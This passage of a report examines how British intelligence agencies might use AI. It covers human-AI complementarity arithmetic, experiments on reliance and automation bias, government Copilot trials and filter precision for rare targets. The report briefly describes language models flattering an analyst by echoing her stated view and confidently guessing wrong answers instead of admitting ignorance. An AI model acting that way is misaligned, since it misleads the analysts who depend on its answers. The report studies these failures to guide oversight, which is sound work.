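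Privacy International also argues that AI may change the agencies' purpose. They would use data to predict threats instead of investigating known ones, which the group compares to a change from spearfishing to trawling. However, the agencies were already collecting data in bulk before the newest AI. In 2016 the group obtained documents about the "bulk personal datasets" that British agencies hold. One of its legal officers told The Intercept (2016) that, by the agencies' own admission, most of the people in them were neither threats nor suspects. AI lets the agencies examine far more of the data they already hold, which gives them a reason to collect more. The group's worry is therefore reasonable, even if the shift is less sudden than its comparison suggests.

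Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but the public often can't see its conclusions. GCHQ wrote in 2021 that it was investing heavily in cloud computing, partly to make AI possible. The committee has since investigated the intelligence agencies' cloud technologies. As prime minister, Starmer (2026) told Parliament in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that he had received the committee's report in January and that the government had replied in March. Both the report and the reply are closed to the public.

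### AiTASHA: which data should an analyst look at first?

Much more is public about AiTASHA (AI Intelligence Triage and Acquisition Support for Human-centred Analysis), the Turing-led project to help analysts decide what to review first and what to collect next. The project has a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which pays for four postdoctoral researchers. The University of Warwick puts the grant at £1 million, Cardiff University's *New research consortium will use AI to support and enhance intelligence analysis* (2025) gives £1.2 million, and Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* gives £1.25 million over two years. These figures are probably for the same grant, rounded differently.

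AiTASHA began at a "sandpit", a week-long event where 60 academics, government scientists and defence and security staff developed research ideas together. It was one of two projects that won funding. Dstl lists the Turing Institute and Warwick, Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Cardiff universities as partners. An earlier notice from Cardiff listed Dundee instead of Heriot-Watt. The government partners are unnamed, so the project is not evidence that GCHQ uses such a tool. If anything, it suggests that part of the government still considered the problem unsolved in late 2025.

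Jim Smith, a statistician at the University of Warwick, said in the university's notice that he and his colleagues build predictive models around the judgements of human experts and plan to use them to interpret electronic data as it streams in. For the washing machine parts, experts might list the stages of a smuggling operation and the traces each stage usually leaves. The software could then estimate how far along the operation was and which missing trace would be most informative.

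The team may choose new data by estimating how much each item could change the assessment, which is a standard method. Suppose an analyst thinks it 50% likely that the new firm is a front. Another intercepted email might move her to 55% or 45%, depending on what is in it. The firm's customs records might move her to 90% or 10%, so they would be much more useful to her, even if the email is easier to get. The calculation is only as reliable as its estimates, which are hard to make for a kind of operation that analysts have rarely seen.

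The partners want to improve the "speed and confidence" of analysts' assessments. The aim of raising confidence is slightly worrying, because a tool can make analysts more confident without making them more accurate. The researchers presumably want confidence that the evidence justifies, and their plans include work on human factors and ethics as well as statistics. To know whether they have succeeded, they will have to measure accuracy too, which is unusually hard in intelligence work.

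### How intelligence differs from office work

A housing association might use AI to sort its tenants' repair requests. Nearly every message is about a repair, and the tenants want the software to understand them. If it files a broken boiler under "not urgent", the tenant rings to complain, and staff can send the message to the software's maker as an example of the error. The worst outcome is usually that someone goes without heating for a week.

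Emails like the freight agent's are a tiny fraction of the total, so software that looks for them can classify almost every message correctly and still produce a list of mostly false alarms. The software is also harder to build because supervised learning needs many labelled examples, and GCHQ may have only a handful of emails from real smugglers of missile parts.

The freight agent is also trying to mislead anyone who reads his messages. If he suspects that software looks for "washing machine parts", he can write about bicycles next month, and the old examples become less useful. In its essay for about:intel, GCHQ acknowledged that AI draws poor conclusions when the past may not predict the future well or when the wider context is essential, and that both are common in its own work. An opponent with AI can also produce thousands of suspicious but harmless messages to keep analysts busy.

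Analysts seldom find out what they missed. If the filter ranks the freight agent's email nine-thousandth, nobody reads it or records an error. The problem gets worse if developers retrain the software on messages that analysts have marked, because analysts mark only what they read, which is mostly what the software ranked highly. The housing association's tenants correct its mistakes for free, but GCHQ would have to pay people to check a random sample of low-ranked messages, nearly all of which would be irrelevant.

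Acting on intelligence can also destroy the evidence of whether it was right. If the minister has the shipment stopped, the smugglers may abandon the route, and nobody learns what they would have sent next. Dstl's researchers had this problem when they tried to test whether AI helped analysts. They could measure the analysts' speed, correct answers, heart rate, speech and opinions, but the experiments were less helpful than they had hoped. They rarely knew what would have happened if someone had made a different decision, and few military staff were free to take part in controlled tests.

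Secrecy makes mistakes harder to fix even when someone finds them. GCHQ can't send the misjudged email to an outside software company, and the analyst may not be free to ask a friend in another organisation whether the same product has failed there. *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, an earlier Turing Institute study reported by UKAuthority, found that people who introduce machine learning need to understand the environments analysts work in, but most of the people who build the best models will never see those environments in an intelligence agency.

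If the software connects names too readily, officials may treat the owner of an honest firm as a suspect, and he may never learn why his shipments keep being stopped. The software can also miss a real connection, in which case the electronics reach the factory and end up in missiles.

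## Do people and AI do better together than apart?

A person and an AI system show complementarity when they do better together than either would alone. Researchers use the term augmentation for the weaker claim that the person does better with AI than without it. Suppose an analyst answers 70 of 100 questions correctly by herself, an AI system answers 80, and the two together answer 76. The AI has helped her, but it would have answered four more questions correctly on its own.

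Which standard matters depends on what GCHQ could do instead. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If GCHQ keeps its 2021 promise of human review, it can't leave the analyst out. But it could presumably translate without a linguist in many cases, so it needs to know whether a linguist with AI translates better than the AI alone.

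### The arithmetic of disagreement

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person gets 70 right and an AI gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the person is. Both are right on 56 questions (70% of 80) and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38. Because each question has only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time they disagree. The AI is right on 24 of these questions and the person on 14.

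The person and the AI have no reason to reconsider an answer they share, so the result depends on how they settle the 38 disagreements. If they toss a coin each time, they get 19 right on average and score 75 overall, which beats the person alone but not the AI alone. To match the AI's 80, they must settle 24 of the 38 correctly, or about 63%. They could do that by always accepting the AI's answer, so the person improves the result only if they settle more than 24 correctly.

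This becomes much harder with a better AI:

| Out of 100 questions | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 66.5 |
| They disagree and the AI is right | 24 | 28.5 |
| They disagree and the person is right | 14 | 3.5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 1.5 |
| Score if a coin settles disagreements | 75 | 82.5 |
| Best possible score | 94 | 98.5 |
| Share of disagreements to settle correctly to match the AI | 63% | 89% |

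With the stronger AI, the two still disagree on 32 questions, but the person is right in only about one disagreement in nine. If she spots half of the cases in which she is right and the AI is wrong, she can wrongly overrule the weaker AI in up to 29% of the disagreements where it is right before the pair does worse than the AI alone. With the stronger AI, the limit is only 6%.

Real errors are rarely independent. A forged document, for example, may mislead both the analyst and the AI. In the worst case, she is right only on questions the 80% AI also gets right. They then disagree on 10 questions, the AI is right on all 10, and she can't improve on its score. In the best case, they never make the same mistake, and a perfect score is possible. An office might therefore do better with the slightly less accurate of two systems if its analysts can spot that system's mistakes.

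### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results from different tests, they measured each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large augmentation effect. But there was no complementarity on average, because people with AI did worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

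Teams fell short of their better member by 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, but beat their better member by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and might be zero, though the statistical evidence for a difference between the two kinds of task is stronger. The researchers suggest that creative work often combines coming up with an idea, which a person may be better at, with a lot of routine filling-in, which AI does well.

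It also mattered who was stronger alone. The team beat both members by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55% for people, 73% for the AI, and 69% for people using the AI. The researchers think people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to go with the AI's answer.

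The hotel figures fit the arithmetic fairly well. If the errors were independent, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI. That is better than chance, but they needed 69% to match the AI's score. So the participants had some ability to judge the AI's answers, but they would have scored higher by always accepting them.

The method may slightly exaggerate the teams' losses, because the researchers compared each team with whichever member scored higher, and when two scores are close, the higher one is often partly due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain much of the loss where the AI was clearly stronger. A more important limit is that in over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. The 2024 results therefore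 apply mostly to the first arrangement, although it is the one governments tend to prefer.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did a similar analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They included 420 papers, nearly all of them new. In October 2026 the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. That loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments, so it isn't good evidence that teams have got worse. There is also no sign that they have got better.

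Only 54 of the 451 experiments on people working with generative AI allowed the second comparison, because the others never tested the AI alone. Nearly nine in ten therefore couldn't have shown complementarity even if it existed.

Teams did better by both measures when the person and the AI divided the work. People also gained more when the AI explained its output, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Online workers gained less than other participants, so tests on them may understate how much AI would help professional analysts. These findings are tentative because the experiments differed in many ways and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

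AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked small samples themselves, and a second AI from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is probably good enough for averages over hundreds of experiments. The age of the AI in those experiments is a bigger concern. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

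The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has also run a pilot experiment, described in its *AI and the future of work*. Researchers set four kinds of work task for 500 people recruited online and randomly chose who could use a model from early 2025. People with the model scored 25% higher on average but took about as long as those without it. On the task closest to an analyst's job, interpreting information for others, people with AI did no better work but finished in 42% less time. On a planning task, AI made no measurable difference. The pilot did not test AI on its own, but the institute plans to run AI agents on the tasks with minimal human input, which would allow a comparison with people using AI.

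A project on security teams will come closer to CHART's subject. The psychologist Lorraine Hope is leading it with colleagues from Loughborough, Bath and Tasmania, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Research explores how humans and AI can work together as effective teams* (2026). They have £60,000 from a network for behavioural science in security and defence. They will review the evidence, then run simulations in which people work with an AI adviser or collaborator. Participants will have to pick out what matters when they have too much information and assess threats when they have too little. The announcement mentions no test of the AI alone. Adding one should take little extra work, since it needs no more volunteers, and without it the project could show augmentation but not complementarity.

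### Office assistants in government

British civil servants have tested AI on a much larger scale, but mostly by asking users how much time it saved them. In late 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) put the average saving at 26 minutes a day, based on a survey in which 7,115 users chose a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. People find it hard to say how long a day's work would have taken without a tool they use all the time, so the figure is rough. Users did like Copilot, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

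The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a better method. It compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for differences such as job role and keenness on AI, it estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But the department hadn't given out licences at random, it had no measurements from before the trial, and the outcomes were still self-reported. The two surveys also asked different questions of different staff, so the better method may not explain the drop from 26 minutes to 19.

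The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is more useful because its researchers also watched people work. Six staff with Copilot and five without did short tasks, and an analyst scored each piece of work out of five without knowing which group had produced it.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
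|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |

So few people took part that one slow or careless person could change any of these averages. Still, the Excel results are a reason to be cautious about surveys. Staff who kept diaries of their Copilot use reported saving 0.6 hours on each data analysis task, even after the researchers had adjusted for unused output and work that staff did only because they had Copilot. But the people under observation were slower with Copilot and made more mistakes. For summaries, which are a large part of an analyst's work, Copilot users took less than a third of the time and did better.

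Saving time doesn't necessarily mean getting more done. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that its staff had become more productive, though it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either. Some users spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. The walk may have been a good use of the time, but a survey that measures only minutes saved doesn't distinguish it from extra work.

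Evidence from government trials also tends to be old by the time it is published. The department's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, published its evaluation of an in-house AI tool eighteen months after the trial ended (*Redbox@DBT trial*, 2026). A department that used these results to choose a system today would be relying on evidence about tools several generations old.

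### Programmers and AI agents

Programmers provide better evidence because their software records most of what they do, and many of them now work with AI agents. Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, reported on more than 1,000 technical staff in government who tried AI coding assistants. Researchers outside government have also measured output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers, some of whom were given an early tool that suggested the next piece of code. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks.

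Newer tools have much larger effects on how much code people write, but not on how much software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers by matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they work, rose by about 40% with code completion, by 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and by 180% once they added agents that work on a task unattended. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished versions they released by 30%.

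The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so extra code mostly waits for someone to deal with it. They also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Intelligence reports could have the same problem. Suppose an analyst spends six hours finding and summarising material for a report, and four checking it and agreeing the wording with colleagues. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the report takes 4.6 hours instead of ten, and the office can produce just over twice as many. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the office could produce only two and a half times as many. To produce more, it would have to speed up the checking or do less of it.

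*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged (changes that colleagues accept into the shared code). Output hardly changed at first, rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI, and kept rising with practice. In the tenth month it was nearly double. The extra changes were larger than before, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

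Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes. Within months, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were, and the remaining human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. The company roughly doubled its output without an obvious fall in quality, since the share of changes it later had to undo stayed flat. That flat share suggests some of the earlier human review hadn't been catching much.

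The company didn't assign AI use at random, so He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the gain AI caused. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI. It put no limit on how much staff could use the tools, and most of the gain came in newer code, with little in old systems. GCHQ would find it harder to rely on a measure like the share of changes that are undone, because what its analysts miss is seldom discovered.

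### Does a stronger AI make the person a drag?

The arithmetic and the experiments support the uncomfortable argument that an office that cares about accuracy should, at some point, stop letting a person overrule its AI at all. AI systems are improving faster than people, so when the two disagree, the person will be right less often and will have more chances to overrule a correct answer. She may also stop trying, as the reviewers who approved code without comment perhaps had. Accuracy then stays close to the AI's own, and the office gets little in return for paying her.

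This argument is fairly strong when the person and the AI answer the same question with the same information and she has the final say, as in most of the 2024 experiments. It is much weaker when she knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%, and two of the AI's five mistakes in every 100 questions come from not knowing something a colleague told her that morning. If she overrules the AI on those two questions and accepts its answer on the rest, the team scores 97. She only has to recognise the two questions where she knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, even if she is much less accurate than the AI overall and poor at judging its answers in general.

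Often the office should give the AI the same information, which would remove her advantage. But an intelligence agency may restrict a source's identity to a handful of people and keep it out of any shared system. Experienced staff also know things nobody has written down, such as which foreign official exaggerates.

There is some weak evidence that context matters. A policy official told the Government Digital Service that Copilot struggled with "nuanced or context-heavy data requiring human judgement". Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade also found it less suitable for their work than other staff did. These are opinions about an assistant from 2024, and the Excel results show that users can misjudge how much a tool helps. CHART could test this directly by giving analysts a relevant fact, withholding it from the AI, and measuring whether the analysts overrule the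 AI only where that fact matters.

Dividing the work in advance avoids most of the problem. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are routine, and the AI gets 95% of those right and the person 70%. The other 20 depend on context, and the AI gets 60% of those right and the person 85%. Alone, the AI would score 88 and the person 73. If the AI answers the routine questions and the person answers the rest, they score 93, and nobody has to settle a disagreement. This works only if someone can sort the questions reliably beforehand. The office would also have to keep checking the division, since the next model may be better than the person at the other 20 questions too.

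The law may require an official to take a decision, and people affected by it may reasonably want someone who can hear their objections and answer for the result. In those cases, whether to use an AI alone doesn't depend only on accuracy, but the difference in accuracy is still worth measuring. If an AI would be right 95% of the time alone and 92% with an official deciding, having the official decide means three more mistakes in every hundred cases. Ministers may find that acceptable, or they may look for a way to keep the official responsible while letting her overrule the AI less often.

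## How much should an analyst trust an AI system?

An analyst who can overrule an AI system needs some idea of when to do so. People usually call this a question of trust, but they use the word for three different things. Trust itself is how far the analyst believes the system will serve her well. Reliance is what she does, such as putting a machine translation into her report unchecked. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and depends mainly on how often it is right about the kind of question she asks.

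Researchers often blur the first two. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies, notes that many studies define trust as relying on another agent or complying with it. But people's attitudes can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, most said they would not put AI-written code into a live system without human review. Yet many described routinely turning to AI as their main source of information and support, and one would simply wait if the model was unavailable.

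An analyst can rely on an AI system too much or too little. Over-reliance is the share of the system's wrong outputs that she accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its correct outputs that she rejects. Suppose a system produces 90 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, and she accepts 81 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Her under-reliance is 10% (9 of 90) and her over-reliance is 40% (4 of 10). Her office could not calculate either rate if it recorded only that she accepted 85 of the 100 outputs.

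Both errors have killed people. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automatic identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) partly blames a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

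### Calibration

An AI system can help an analyst decide what to check by giving a confidence level with each answer. This works if the confidence levels are well calibrated, meaning that they match the share of answers that are right. Suppose a system gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. If these levels are well calibrated, about 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right, which leaves 25 errors. An analyst with time to check 50 answers will find about 20 errors if she checks the 60% group, compared with 12 or 13 if she picks answers at random.

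Now suppose that only 35 of the "90%" answers are right, and 40 of the "60%" ones. The system still gets 75 out of 100 right, but an analyst who checks the less confident group now finds only 10 errors, and would do better to pick answers to check at random.

Good calibration isn't enough by itself. A system that gives every answer 75% confidence and gets 75% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help an analyst choose which answers to check. Calibration can also get worse as the material changes. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), the full report of the Turing Institute's study for GCHQ, cites research in which 91% of machine learning models got worse over time as new data drifted away from their training data.

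### When the target is rare

Suppose an agency collects a million messages, of which 100 matter. Its filter catches 95% of the important ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 999,900. The filter therefore raises 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its 10,094 flags are correct.

An analyst who spends 30 seconds on each flagged message needs 84 hours to read them all, and finds an important one every 53 minutes on average. After the first few hundred, her best guess about each new flag is that it is a false alarm, and that guess is right 99% of the time. If boredom makes her overlook a fifth of the 95 important messages the filter caught, she finds 76 of the original 100.

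The agency could make the filter stricter, so that it wrongly flags only one harmless message in 100,000, but this usually means missing more of the important messages. The stricter filter in this table catches 60, an invented but plausible figure.

| Out of 1,000,000 messages, 100 of them important | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Important messages flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,999 | 10 |
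| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 86% |
| Important messages missed | 5 | 40 |

With the stricter filter, the analyst has only 70 messages to read, and nearly all of them matter. She will probably come to expect flags to be right, and may accept some of the ten that are wrong. She may also start to treat unflagged messages as safe, though 40 of them are important. Kahn and colleagues call the first mistake an error of commission and the second an error of omission. They cite a 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

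An analyst can't see any of this from a single accuracy figure. The original filter classifies 99% of messages correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly. Hughes and colleagues recommend giving analysts more useful measures, such as precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of important messages caught). They suggest then simplifying these into the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and finally into one confidence rating for ministers. If "accuracy" here means the share of items classified correctly, the rating would be badly misleading for rare targets.

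### Who follows AI advice?

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on AI advice in a national security setting, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the UK, the US, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

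People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. "Background" combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know a lot have a better idea of its limits.

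That may well be right, but changing an answer isn't the same as over-reliance, since some of the advice was correct. A smaller but more informative analysis in the same paper covered people who had done badly in the practice rounds. The share of their changes after AI advice that were for the better rose from around 50%, no better than chance, to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. So people who know more about AI seem to be better at telling good advice from bad. The evidence at the top of the scale is thin, though, because only 25 of about 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

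In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8% of cases and the comparison group in 18%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' skill in the practice rounds, background in AI and attitudes to it. Those attitudes didn't predict who would follow wrong advice, which is another reason to study how people use a system as well as how they feel about it.

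Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that people ignore good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. This looks doubtful, because they seem to have counted rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. The 236 cadets each did five of the easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes roughly 519 rounds with advice. The researchers counted 516, nearly all of them. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so correct advice must often have agreed with their first answer. Cadets probably rejected correct advice much less often than the paper suggests.

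### What do intelligence analysts need?

Studies of intelligence analysts are much smaller and are more informative about trust than about reliance. In *SmartBook* (2023), ten analysts tried a system that drafts situation reports. Their trust in it grew gradually, as it might in a new colleague. Two said their trust depended on how much harm a mistake could do. That is a sensible rule, since an arrest may require a better system than a background note does.

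An analyst's trust in an AI system can also depend on other people. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes cases in which a person's trust in an AI depended on how others interacted with it, not only on what they said in its favour. For example, an analyst might lose faith in a tool after watching a colleague reword a question until the tool gave the answer he wanted. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) found that involving users in a system's development also affects their trust. These influences can help when introducing a good system, but they also allow trust to spread through an office without anyone having checked the system's record.

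The Turing Institute's *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022) is the British study closest to the new centre's subject. According to UKAuthority, the researchers consulted "stakeholders", who could include analysts, managers and software developers. They concluded that analysts should help test prototypes, and that machine learning should be built into the tools and routines analysts already have. They also wanted a standard vocabulary for discussing machine learning, data scientists on hand as a support service, and explanations suited to each user's expertise. Anna Knack, the lead author, said it was hard to know how much technical information about a model's performance would keep users' trust at the right level.

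The institute's later study for GCHQ was more specific about what builds confidence. Hughes and colleagues interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, including analysts and other officials. Participants said a record of past uses would help them judge a model's accuracy, and that people needed a chance to learn by trial and error. One wanted "meaningful bumps in the road" to make people question the model's output.

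The researchers also gave 16 senior officials fictional AI findings about a threat to an election. The officials questioned these much more closely than they normally question intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI had spotted an event than that it had worked out the cause, and they wanted other sources to confirm its findings.

An analyst can reasonably ask for confirmation from other sources, but those sources have to be independent. If the same filter chose all the messages the analyst reads, the second and third can agree with the first just because the filter tends to select messages of that kind.

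### Fluent and flattering answers

Language models make over-reliance easier because their wrong answers are usually as well written as their right ones. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a model's answers and measured how much of the false information ended up in participants' finished work. Participants could have checked the answers using a search engine on the same screen.

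*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports the results of that experiment, in which 77 people answered quiz questions, summarised articles and planned trips. Those who relied too much on the model often copied whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task. Some participants hesitated over a falsehood but accepted it anyway. This may be the most useful finding for an intelligence agency, because it suggests that telling analysts to be sceptical won't be enough unless they also have the time and means to act on their doubts.

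The same paper cites a 2025 experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was more persuasive in political debates than human opponents when it had personal information about the people it was debating. The paper treats this as evidence that fluent writing persuades people, but it is at least as much evidence that using personal information does. An analyst's system might also have such information if it keeps a record of her past work.

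A model may also flatter an analyst by repeating her own view. If she writes "I think this firm is a front for smugglers" and the model agrees, she may mistake its answer for a second opinion. Hughes and colleagues warn of a related loop, in which people rate an AI's answers highly for confirming what they already believe, and developers use those ratings to adjust it. An analyst can easily test for flattery by asking the same question in two new sessions, hinting in one that the firm is guilty and in the other that it is honest. If the answer changes to match the hint, she should give it no weight.

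### How often do models guess?

An analyst would find it easier to rely on a model that declined to answer when it lacked the relevant knowledge. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this. A language model generated its 6,000 questions, which cover six fields, from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most earlier tests encouraged guessing because they gave marks for right answers and took none off for wrong ones.

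The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The firm published figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's two Gemini models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The last column of this table shows what each rate would mean for a model that answered 60% of questions correctly, a figure assumed here to keep the comparison simple.

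| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if 60 are right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

These are very large differences between models that an office might otherwise treat as interchangeable. But a low rate doesn't make a model the best choice. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six wrong answers, while one that gets 40 right and guesses on 11% of the rest gives about seven and leaves 53 unanswered. On an earlier results page from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

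Developers publish their own hallucination rates, which may measure something quite different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and changed it to 2% within hours. That 2% and the 59% can both be right, because a rate that includes the questions a model gets right can be much lower than one that leaves them out. Artificial Analysis also tests what models can recall, whereas an analyst will often give the model the documents it needs. An agency would have to measure the rate on its own material.

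### What reduces misplaced trust?

Training has the largest measured difference in its favour, the ten percentage points between the public and West Point cadets, who all learn to work with AI as part of their course. But the cadets weren't assigned to West Point at random, and the academy may attract people who are harder to sway. The two surveys were also three years apart. Ellison (2026) argues in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* that analysts urgently need training in AI, but doesn't measure its effect. The nine-country results are also a reason for caution about short courses. If people with a moderate background follow AI advice most readily, an afternoon's introduction could make some analysts worse. CHART could test this fairly easily by training a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts, then giving the whole group the same mixture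 of right and wrong outputs.

Telling people how reliable a system is changes their behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI had supposedly had "extensive testing and training" than when it was still being tested. The cadets responded more strongly, and changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from a source described as well tested, human or AI. This shows that cadets pay attention to such labels, which helps them only if the labels are true. Kahn and colleagues take it as a sign of good judgement, but the experiment assigned correct advice at random, so the source described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

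A third remedy is to make people answer before they see the AI's output, to prevent anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, so they don't measure how much it helps. The public still switched to wrong advice in 18% of cases, so it doesn't solve the problem completely. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to question an AI's output and verify it independently, and answering first may help with that. It suits an analyst who is judging whether a firm is a front, but it doesn't work for filtering a million messages, because that is too many for people to read first.

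For filtering, the most promising remedy is to plant test cases with known answers. The agency could hide 500 realistic invented messages among the million before the filter runs. The filter should flag about 475 of them. Roughly one flag in 19 would then be worth finding, instead of one in 106, and the analyst would find something every nine or ten minutes. The agency would also learn what share of the planted messages she picked out, to within about four percentage points, and what the filter misses, which is almost impossible to discover by checking unflagged messages at random. Only five of the nearly 990,000 unflagged messages would be important real ones, so someone reading one every 30 seconds would need about 1,650 hours to find the first.

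The evidence for this remedy is mostly arithmetic so far. The closest thing to it in the aircraft experiments was five practice rounds in which participants learned immediately whether they were right. People who got all five right later changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. But the practice rounds taught participants about their own skill rather than the AI's, and people who are good at spotting aircraft need less advice anyway.

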